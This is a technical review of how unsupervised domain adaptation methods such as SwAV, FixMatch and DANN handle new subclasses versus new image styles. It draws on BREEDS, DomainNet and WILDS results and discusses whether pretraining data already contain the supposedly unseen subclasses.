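| Source | No | 67.3 | 49.1 | 71.5 | 58.5 | 61.6 |
| Source and target | No | 74.1 | 57.4 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| None | Yes | 71.1 | 56.8 | 78.0 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Source | Yes | 75.0 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Source and target | Yes | 82.6 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 74.7 |

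Only the first two rows describe networks that have never seen a target image. In these rows, source-only pretraining improves accuracy by 7.1 points on Living-17 and by about 3 or 4 on each of the other tasks. Adding the target images to the pretraining set gains another 6.8 points on Living-17, 8.3 on Non-living-26, 5.4 on Entity-13 and 8.1 on Entity-30. The source images therefore account for half of SwAV's gain on Living-17, and for between a quarter and just over a third on the other three tasks.

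FixMatch also uses the target images, but it only partly makes up for their absence from pretraining. Including them in pretraining adds 7.2 points on average without FixMatch and still adds 4.5 points with it. FixMatch, in turn, adds 8.6 points after source-only pretraining and 5.9 after pretraining on both domains, so the network gains something from each use of the target images that it doesn't get from the other.

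Without target images, the average rises from 57.5% to 61.6%, compared with 74.7% for the full method. About three quarters of STOC's advantage over standard training therefore depends on having seen the new subclasses. This estimate may be slightly too high, because Garg and colleagues did not include a target-only run, and their larger pretraining set also has more images overall.

### Why the studies disagree about source images

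On Living-17, the two studies report similar scores when pretraining covers both domains (75.1% and 74.1%). But source-only pretraining raises the score by 7.1 points in one study and lowers it by 0.6 in the other. Shen and colleagues report the higher baseline and the lower pretrained score.

They used a ResNet-50, while Garg and colleagues used a ResNet-18. A larger network may need more images than the source alone provides, but no run tests this.

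Augmentation probably explains some of the gap. Shen and colleagues used the same augmentation for standard training as for SwAV. In the other study, standard training used strong augmentation, with blanked-out blocks and random distortions, but not the mixture of large and small crops used in SwAV pretraining. When Shen and colleagues switched standard training to SwAV's augmentation, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on Living-17 and did not change on Entity-30. A 3.1-point effect would account for less than half of the 7.1 points.

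The labelled stage differs too. On Entity-30, Shen and colleagues trained only a last layer on frozen features, which matched a network trained in full. Fine-tuning the whole network, as Garg and colleagues did, might have produced a small gain like their 2.8 points. On Living-17 both studies fine-tuned the whole network, but Shen and colleagues did so for 100 passes, against 500 for standard training. Garg and colleagues followed the number of passes recommended by each benchmark's creators, apparently for all methods, so their pretrained networks may have had full labelled training after pretraining. I suspect this difference in labelled training matters more than the size of the network, though nobody has isolated its effect.

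The benefit of target images depends less on these choices. Adding them to source-only pretraining gains 12.4 and 6.8 points on Living-17, and 9.7 and 8.1 points on Entity-30.

### Pretraining on all of ImageNet

Shen and colleagues also tried networks pretrained without labels on the whole of ImageNet, which contains both domains and hundreds of other classes. Besides SwAV, they used Barlow Twins and DINO, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another view of the same image. The target accuracies after training on source labels, in per cent, were:

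| Method | Passes through ImageNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 400 | 82.0 | 65.9 |
| DINO | 800 | 83.1 | 64.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 1,000 | 85.1 | 64.5 |

Only SwAV has a matching run on the BREEDS images alone. Compared with that run, training on the wider data adds 6.9 points on Living-17 and 3.9 on Entity-30. Barlow Twins comes first on one task and last on the other. The table is weak evidence about which method is best, because it gives only one figure per method and the training lengths differ.

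The best Living-17 score is almost level with the 86.0% from Santurkar and colleagues' linear probe, which needed target labels.

The gain may come from having seen the target subclasses without labels or from more training, and the two are hard to separate. Living-17 uses 68 of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a pass through ImageNet covers nearly fifteen times as many images, and 400 such passes amount to far more training. For Entity-30, which uses 240 classes, the factor is only about four. Its smaller gain is consistent with the training explanation, although the frozen features may also have lowered that score.

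The extra images may also fill the gap between the source and target subclasses. ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds of dog, and Living-17 uses four of them. Some of the others surely look like something between a Pekinese and a papillon, and in Cai and colleagues' theory of label propagation they could connect the two, as rose hips could connect strawberries with acorns. Pretraining on all of ImageNet except the target subclasses would test this, but Shen and colleagues did not include such a run. If accuracy stayed near 82%, the network would not need papillons in its pretraining data, as long as it had enough images of other dogs.

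Wide pretraining doesn't guarantee a high score either. Cai and colleagues' source-only baseline on Entity-30 also started from ImageNet-wide SwAV features, but it scored 9 points lower than Shen and colleagues' network. Cai and colleagues used a different random split, and they may have updated the whole network, whereas Shen and colleagues kept the features fixed. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, citing earlier work, notes that fine-tuning can damage pretrained features.

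### What "unseen" means for a pretrained network

Most image classifiers in practical use start from pretrained weights, and "unseen subclass" then means different things depending on where the weights come from.

Supervised ImageNet weights come from a network trained to distinguish papillons from 999 other classes, using about 1,300 photographs labelled "papillon". If we attach a new last layer and train it on bloodhounds and Pekinese, the only information missing from the training labels is that a papillon counts as a dog. A good score on Living-17 would therefore show that the features are useful for recognising subclasses they were already trained to recognise.

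Self-supervised weights are learned from the same photographs without their labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation allows this, so the comparison with other methods is fair if those methods get the same photographs. Weights trained on all of ImageNet do not meet this condition, so Shen and colleagues keep them separate from their main comparison.

Labels have had some influence even on SwAV's results. Shen and colleagues took nearly all of SwAV's settings from its original ImageNet version, and researchers usually test such methods by how well a linear classifier can separate ImageNet's classes using their features. They therefore developed these methods partly by checking them against labels that include "papillon". This is a weak form of oracle selection, and its effect is probably small, but it applies to every SwAV result on BREEDS.

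Image-text models learn from captioned photographs. CLIP, the best known, learns to match each photograph to its caption. A caption can reveal that a subclass belongs to a superclass, information that a model tested on subclass shift is not supposed to get in training. For example, "our papillon is the sweetest dog" names both the breed and the superclass. CLIP can also classify a photograph without any source images, by comparing it with the phrase "a photo of a dog", and its representation of "dog" already draws on the captioned papillons in its training data.

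*Enabling Validation* adapts CLIP to several benchmarks, including Living-17 and Entity-30, and states that CLIP's pretraining data have no overlap with the paper's ImageNet-related datasets. This statement is about shared photographs, so CLIP could still have seen other photographs of the same kinds of object. The same paper searches LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for captions that contain ImageNet class names. It aims to collect about 550 images per class, though some classes have fewer and some matches are wrong, such as a yellow umbrella for "lemon". LAION-400M is not CLIP's own training set, but both come from the web, and a model trained on such data has very likely seen captioned photographs of papillon dogs.

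The paper's own method also trains on the images it retrieves, and Living-17 and Entity-30 share the collection made for ImageNet. If that collection covers all the subclasses of each label, the training data contain papillons labeled as dogs, and the target subclasses are no longer unseen in any sense. A high score there would then be poor evidence of extrapolation, though this is not a flaw in a paper about learning from few images.

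### Tests that keep new subclasses out of pretraining

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* avoids the problem for networks pretrained on the standard thousand ImageNet classes. The held-out subclasses in its main ImageNet test are not among those thousand, so these networks saw neither their photographs nor their labels in pretraining.

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch correctly classified 91.0% of images from familiar subclasses and 60.7% of those from new ones. Replacing it with a frozen network pretrained on standard ImageNet left the gap of about 30 points essentially unchanged. On Living-17, by contrast, pretraining that included the target subclasses closed much of the gap. This suggests that much of the improvement came from exposure to the new subclasses, and much less from general visual ability.

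I would not rely heavily on this result, though. The 383 familiar subclasses already include 117 kinds of dog, so the pretraining presumably added few new kinds, if any. It mostly added unrelated objects and finer labels, so we can't tell from the experiment whether seeing other, intermediate breeds would help. In a separate control on Living-17 and Non-living-26, a two-stage procedure that starts from a network trained on fine labels had about the same accuracy as training on the superclasses directly, which suggests that the finer labels make little difference.

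Pretraining made the new subclasses easier to detect. When an image from a new subclass was compared with one from a familiar subclass, the new one was farther from its nearest class centre 75% of the time, up from 45% without pretraining. Average confidence also fell more on new subclasses, by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar animals, but it isn't enough to label them.

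Having many labelled subclasses may reduce the need for target images. In the same study's test on biological species, the training data has an average of about 137 species for each of the 25 orders. Networks trained from scratch lost 7 to 13 points of accuracy on new species, compared with 29 to 37 points on Living-17. Part of the difference is that their accuracy was lower to begin with, since the ResNet-50 reached only 76.2% on familiar species. Species within an order may also look more alike than two breeds of dog. But the ImageNet test shows a similar pattern within a single dataset, where the network was less overconfident about a label's new subclasses when that label had more subclasses in training (a rank correlation of −0.82).

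A study of rubbish sorting seems at first to contradict the finding about pretraining. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), three networks with ImageNet weights scored 100% when photographs of the same object could occur in both training and test data. They still scored between 97.9% and 98.8% when every test object was new. A small network without pretraining fell from 96.9% to 81.4%. (The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed items and false alarms and averages the result over classes.)

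But a new object is a much smaller shift than a new subclass. ImageNet has several labelled classes of bottle, for example, so pretraining had probably already covered the relevant subclasses. This would then be another case where pretraining helps with subclasses it has covered. The pretrained networks also differ in architecture from the small one, so the 15-point drop does not measure the effect of pretraining alone.

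Better architectures do not clearly substitute for seeing the target subclasses without labels. When trained from scratch, newer architectures did little or no better than a ResNet-18 on both the main ImageNet test and Living-17. The diffusion models in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* seem more promising.

The question is open for today's large image-text models. In August 2026, *Subtype Robustness* still listed it as untested whether they behave differently on new subclasses. Its held-out classes would not settle the question, because an obscure breed missing from standard ImageNet can easily be named and pictured somewhere on the web. A proper test would have to remove the held-out subclasses from the pretraining data and train the model again. Searching the captions for "papillon" would find many of the photographs but miss those whose captions don't name the breed.

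## New subclasses compared with new image styles

A classifier might learn the class "dog" from labelled photographs that include bloodhounds but no papillons. Classifying a photograph of a papillon then requires concept-level extrapolation, which means applying a class to kinds of object that are absent from its labelled examples. Classifying a pencil sketch of a bloodhound requires style-level transfer, which means recognising the same kinds of object when they are rendered differently. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of restyled images, isolates style-level transfer by defining each domain as a style. For example, the source domain might use a cloud style and the target domain a Chinese painting style, with the same classes in both.

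### What would count as extrapolation

If a network has never trained on images of papillons, labeled or unlabeled, it must extrapolate from the source data alone to classify one as a dog. Networks with standard training correctly classify about 60% of the Living-17 target images this way.

A network with a thousand unlabelled papillons has an easier task, because it can learn that these images belong together and then label them as a group. Living-17 has 34 target subclasses, so a network that had sorted the target images perfectly by subclass would have only 34 labels left to choose. A few papillons that resemble Pekinese could determine the label of all the others.

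A test could include papillons in the unlabelled data but leave out Great Pyrenees. If accuracy then rose equally on both breeds, the unlabelled images would have improved the network's concept of a dog, whereas if it rose only on papillons, the network would have just learned to label the papillon cluster as dogs. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues report this test, but labelling clusters is the more likely explanation for most of their gains, since pretraining on source images alone helped much less.

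The equivalent test for style would leave sketches of dogs out of the unlabelled data and keep sketches of everything else. Adaptation would probably still help somewhat with sketches of dogs, because a change of style is similar in every class.

### Carrying a style from one class to another

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran a version of the style test with captioned images. They trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs of every class, plus various images from DomainNet, whose styles also include paintings and clip art. The test images were always sketches of the same held-out classes. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

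| Images added to the photographs | Without other styles | With other styles |
|---|---|---|
| No sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Sketches of other classes in the test | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Sketches of classes outside the test | 27.1 | 36.9 |
| Sketches of the held-out classes too | – | 44.3 |

Adding paintings, clip art and other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although none of the added images were sketches, so labelled data alone was enough for transfer to a new style. Adding sketches of some of the test's classes did not improve accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning every sketch to a class it had seen sketched in training. When they instead added sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, the shortcut did no harm, and accuracy was about 7 points higher than for models trained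 without sketches.

A style can therefore carry over from one class to another, but some styles are too different from the others. None of the mixtures enabled the models to generalise to DomainNet's "quickdraw" images, which are rough doodles. Kempf and colleagues think this is because quickdraw lacks features in common with the other styles. Similarly, an acorn may lack features in common with a strawberry.

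### How alike the two domains look

In the theory of contrastive pretraining, labels transfer if augmentation connects images of the same class across domains more often than images that differ in both class and domain. Shen and colleagues estimated this connectivity for Living-17 and for four styles of DomainNet: photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. They used a version with 40 of the 345 classes. For each pair of groups, such as source dogs and target dogs, they did the following:

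1. They labelled the training images of one group 0 and those of the other group 1, and discarded all other images.
2. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 100 passes to tell the two groups apart under strong augmentation.
3. They measured its error on augmented test images and used this as the estimate of connectivity.

An error of 50% means that the classifier can't tell two equally large groups apart, and an error of zero means that it always can. DomainNet has far more images of some classes than of others, so the researchers gave less weight to pairs of very unequal size. The average errors, in per cent, were:

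| The two groups differ in | Living-17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only (α) | 36.6 | 27.4 |
| Class only (β) | 21.4 | 32.9 |
| Both (γ) | 19.6 | 25.1 |

Both datasets meet the theory's conditions, since α and β exceed γ, but the order of α and β is reversed between them. On Living-17, distinguishing familiar dog breeds from new ones was harder for the classifier than distinguishing dogs from another class, such as bears, in the same domain. On DomainNet, distinguishing a photograph from a sketch of the same kind of object was easier than distinguishing two kinds of object in the same style. By this measure, changing the breed alters an image less than changing the style.

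The connection that lets labels transfer across domains is also much stronger on Living-17, where α is 1.87 times γ. On DomainNet, the ratio is between 1.04 and 1.20 for every pair of styles. Photographs and paintings have the highest of these ratios and are the only pair in which α also exceeds β. Paintings are thus a milder change from photographs than sketches or clip art are, and style shifts vary widely in difficulty, as subclass shifts do.

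### How far to trust the reversal

Shen and colleagues warn that these errors may be too high, because each classifier was trained on only two small groups of images. Living-17 has about 2,600 training images per class and domain. The full DomainNet averages about 290 per class and style, so a lack of data may have raised its errors more than Living-17's.

A classifier's error is only an upper limit on how much two groups overlap, since another classifier may do better. Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement with linear classifiers on SwAV features and found that the earlier errors were too high. On Living-17, the error between old and new subclasses of the same class fell from 36.6% to 12.7%, and the error between classes in the same domain fell from 21.4% to 2.1%. On DomainNet, the error was 7.5% between styles and 7.0% between classes, so styles were no longer easier to tell apart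 than classes. With a fine-tuned CLIP model, these errors were 4.6% and 1.4%, so classes were easier to tell apart than styles, as on Living-17. The researchers suggest that CLIP's captions may describe what an image shows more than its style.

The reversal therefore depends on the classifier, but old and new subclasses are harder to tell apart than two image styles both for networks trained from scratch and for linear classifiers on SwAV features.

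The features that identify a class change less between subclasses, such as dog breeds, than between image styles, such as photographs and sketches. On SwAV features, the cosine similarity between a class's source and target classifiers was 0.40 on Living-17 but averaged 0.19 on DomainNet, where no pair of styles exceeded 0.23. Part of this difference may come from the size of the datasets, because classifiers trained on fewer images have noisier weights, which would also lower their similarity. Fine-tuning on source labels raised the DomainNet average to 0.26.

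### Whether connectivity predicts accuracy

For the twelve combinations of a source style and a target style in DomainNet, Shen and colleagues fitted the formula

target accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 × (β/γ)^2.7

to SwAV's improvement over the worst combination with the same target. It fits well, with an R² of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit is much worse for DANN (0.23 to 0.51) and for SENTRY (0.22 at most). This supports the idea that connectivity matters particularly for contrastive pretraining. However, the measurements are the same in both directions between two styles, so the twelve combinations contain only six independent pairs of ratios. The large exponent also can't hold beyond DomainNet. With Living-17's ratio of 1.87, the formula gives a value hundreds of times larger than for any pair of styles.

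Measurements on two other datasets in *Connect Later* are harder to reconcile with the formula:

| Dataset | α | β | γ | Standard training | After SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (new camera locations) | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
| Camelyon (new hospitals) | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 65.2 | 91.4 |

The scores are macro-F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for Camelyon. On iWildCam, α is larger than β, as on Living-17, and α/γ is 1.53. On Camelyon, α is smaller than β, as on DomainNet, and α/γ is 1.05. Yet SwAV barely helps on iWildCam and helps greatly on Camelyon, so the order of α and β is a poor predictor of whether pretraining will work. iWildCam also violates the condition β > γ, but this is a weak explanation for SwAV's small gain there, because β and γ differ by just 0.005 in averages over 15 pairs of groups.

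### Gains on subclasses, styles and other shifts

If old and new breeds look more alike than photographs and sketches, methods that use unlabelled data might be expected to help more with breeds. Garg and colleagues tested the same methods on four other datasets. VisDA goes from synthetic renderings to real images, and Office-Home goes from product pictures to art, clip art and ordinary photographs. FMoW goes from older satellite images to newer ones, and CIFAR→CINIC from one collection of small photographs to another. Only the first two are clear style shifts. The table gives standard training's target accuracy in per cent and each method's gain over it in points:

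| Dataset | Standard training | FixMatch | Contrastive pretraining | Both (STOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, average of four tasks | 57.5 | +10.6 | +11.0 | +17.1 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | +17.1 | +42.6 | +49.2 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | +1.0 | +13.1 | +17.6 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +8.8 |
| CIFAR→CINIC | 74.3 | +3.9 | +3.2 | +5.6 |

FixMatch and contrastive pretraining are nearly tied on BREEDS, but contrastive pretraining is far ahead on both style shifts. The low baselines make it hard to conclude from this that pseudo-labelling suits new subclasses and contrastive pretraining suits new styles.

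Contrastive pretraining removes 54% of the errors on VisDA and 26% on BREEDS. The network starts at 21% accuracy on VisDA and 57% on BREEDS, which leaves more room to improve on VisDA but does not fully explain the larger gain there. FixMatch removes a similar share of the errors on both, 22% on VisDA and 25% on BREEDS.

On Office-Home, the network performs poorly even without a shift. With 10% of the labels, standard training reached only 32% on new product pictures, compared with 99% on new synthetic images in VisDA. FixMatch can't help much when nine out of ten of the network's guesses are wrong. Contrastive pretraining on the product pictures alone reached 21.7% on the other styles, and adding unlabelled images of those styles raised this only to 22.8%, so most of the gain from pretraining on Office-Home doesn't come from seeing the new styles. On VisDA, however, adding real images to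 the synthetic ones in pretraining raised accuracy from 33.3% to 63.2%.

FMoW and CIFAR→CINIC don't fit a simple division between concepts and styles either. FixMatch is slightly ahead on CIFAR→CINIC but barely helps on FMoW. Garg and colleagues also used different networks, with a ResNet-18 for BREEDS and ResNet-50s for VisDA, Office-Home and FMoW.

### Photographs as the target

Shen and colleagues found that DANN slightly outperformed SwAV on DomainNet, with average accuracies of 45.8% and 44.9%. Both used strong augmentation, and standard training with the same augmentation reached 37.7%. DANN was less accurate than SwAV on Living-17 and Entity-30. These results might suggest that feature alignment is better suited to new styles, where one common change affects every class, than to new subclasses.

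But the overall DomainNet averages conceal large differences. The next table groups the twelve combinations by the role of photographs:

| Combinations | Standard training | DANN | SENTRY | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs as target (3) | 36.7 | 46.2 | 35.9 | 59.9 |
| Photographs as source (3) | 46.8 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| No photographs (6) | 33.6 | 41.2 | 17.7 | 34.6 |
| All (12) | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |

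All methods except SENTRY have strong augmentation in this table. SENTRY has its default augmentation, with which it did better on average.

SwAV gains 23 points over standard training when the target consists of photographs, but an average of only 2 points on the other nine combinations. DANN's gain is much steadier, at 7 to 10 points in each group. The target also consists of real images on VisDA, where contrastive pretraining gained 43 points. SwAV's gain therefore depends heavily on the target style, and knowing only that the style changes does little to predict it.

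Two things could explain why photographs are a favourable target. Researchers developed SwAV's augmentations and settings on ImageNet photographs. DomainNet also has more photographs than sketches, about 173,000 against 69,000 in the full version, so the network has more unlabelled target images to learn from. No experiment separates these explanations. BREEDS uses ImageNet photographs in both domains, so SwAV has the first advantage on every BREEDS task.

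SENTRY's average is low because its accuracy is very low on some combinations of source and target styles. It is the best of the four methods when the source consists of photographs, and it also does well when the source consists of sketches. When the source consists of paintings or clip art, its accuracy is below 10% on five of the six combinations, and on three of them it is below the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 classes. SENTRY is designed for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but here it started from networks that often classified less than a quarter of the target images correctly, so its failures are evidence about the effect of a weak starting network more than about the effect of a change in style.

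DANN's lead over SwAV is too small to support a ranking, especially because its settings again came from oracle selection. When Shen and colleagues shortened DANN's training to match SwAV's number of passes, its average fell to 45.0%, almost the same as SwAV's. DANN also does not help more with styles than with subclasses in this study. Its gain over standard training with the same augmentation is 8.1 points on DomainNet and 8.0 on Living-17, though only 5.0 on Entity-30.

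In the study's remaining dataset, the source and target are both photographs but come from different collections. The source is STL-10, which is drawn from ImageNet, and the target is CIFAR-10. SimCLR, another contrastive method, reached 75.4% after pretraining on CIFAR images, compared with 57.4% for standard training and 55.2% for DANN with strong augmentation. Contrastive pretraining again gave a large gain when the target images were photographs.

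### What else differs between the benchmarks

Both domains of a BREEDS task come from one collection of photographs, but the domains of DomainNet differ in more than style. Each DomainNet style has its own class proportions, which can make perfect alignment harmful, and clip art of dogs may show different breeds from photographs of dogs. A fair comparison would train a network on photographs of bloodhounds and other source subclasses, then test it on photographs of papillons and on restyled photographs of bloodhounds. It would use equal numbers of images and equal class proportions. The restyling in *Stylized Meta-Album* could supply the new styles, and the BREEDS hierarchy could supply the new subclasses.

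The evidence that new subclasses and new image styles require different methods will remain indirect until someone runs that test. Perhaps the clearest hint is that training on stylised images, which is meant to make networks less sensitive to texture, made them perform worse on new subclasses.

### WILDS 2.0 and pretrained networks

Most of these comparisons train networks from scratch, which few people would do in practice. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested similar methods in more realistic conditions. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets of satellite images, tissue samples, wildlife pictures, wheat fields, molecules and text. Many of the networks start from pretrained weights. The researchers also ran their code on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches, to check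 that it worked. These are some of the target scores:

| Dataset | Standard training | DANN | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, photographs to sketches | 35.9 | 39.4 | 50.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |
| Camelyon | 82.0 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.8 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| iWildCam, macro-F1 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |

On DomainNet, starting from ImageNet weights, FixMatch gains 14.3 points and SwAV gains 2.3. The ranking is reversed on VisDA and Office-Home, so contrastive pretraining does not have a general advantage on style shifts. The pretrained weights probably explain FixMatch's large gain, because they improve its first guesses. They explain SwAV's small gain less convincingly, since SwAV also gained only 1.5 points on this shift when Shen and colleagues trained from scratch. Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings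 using target labels, as is common on DomainNet, so the reported gains may be too high.

Despite the success on sketches, FixMatch fell below standard training on all three other datasets in the table. Across the eight WILDS datasets, the only clear successes were Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon and FMoW. The researchers suspect that FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels too quickly. Noisy Student, by contrast, trains a network fully before replacing its pseudo-labels.

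Gains on Camelyon also depend on the baseline. SwAV improves on standard training by 26 points in *Connect Later*, where the baseline used no augmentation, but by 9 points here, where it did use augmentation. Results on this dataset also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for standard training and 9.2 for DANN. This variation may partly explain why DANN loses almost 14 points here but gained nearly 10 in RLSbench.

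Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the weak results overall. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten settings for most methods and chose among them using labelled data from a separate shifted domain, which a learner usually lacks. The unlabelled FMoW images were also informative, since training with their labels raised worst-region accuracy to 58.7%. Noisy Student captured only about an eighth of that gain. On iWildCam, the unlabelled images came from additional cameras rather than the target cameras, which may be why no method helped.

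The molecule dataset is probably the WILDS dataset most like BREEDS, because its target molecules have structural cores, or scaffolds, that do not occur in the labelled data. Standard training had an average precision of 28.3%, compared with 27.5% for Noisy Student and 20.4% for DANN. But the experiments used no augmentation, which FixMatch and SwAV both depend on, because there were no good methods for altering molecules. It is therefore unclear whether new scaffolds are harder to adapt to than new breeds, or whether molecules are only harder to augment.

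*Connect Later* gets better results by designing the alteration for the shift. For Camelyon it varies the stain colours, and for iWildCam it pastes animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. Applying these alterations while fine-tuning a pretrained network raised the best published scores by about one point on each dataset. This approach suits style shifts, where someone can often describe the change without knowing the target labels. It is much harder to apply to BREEDS, because anyone designing an alteration that turns bloodhounds into papillons would already need to know that papillons are dogs.
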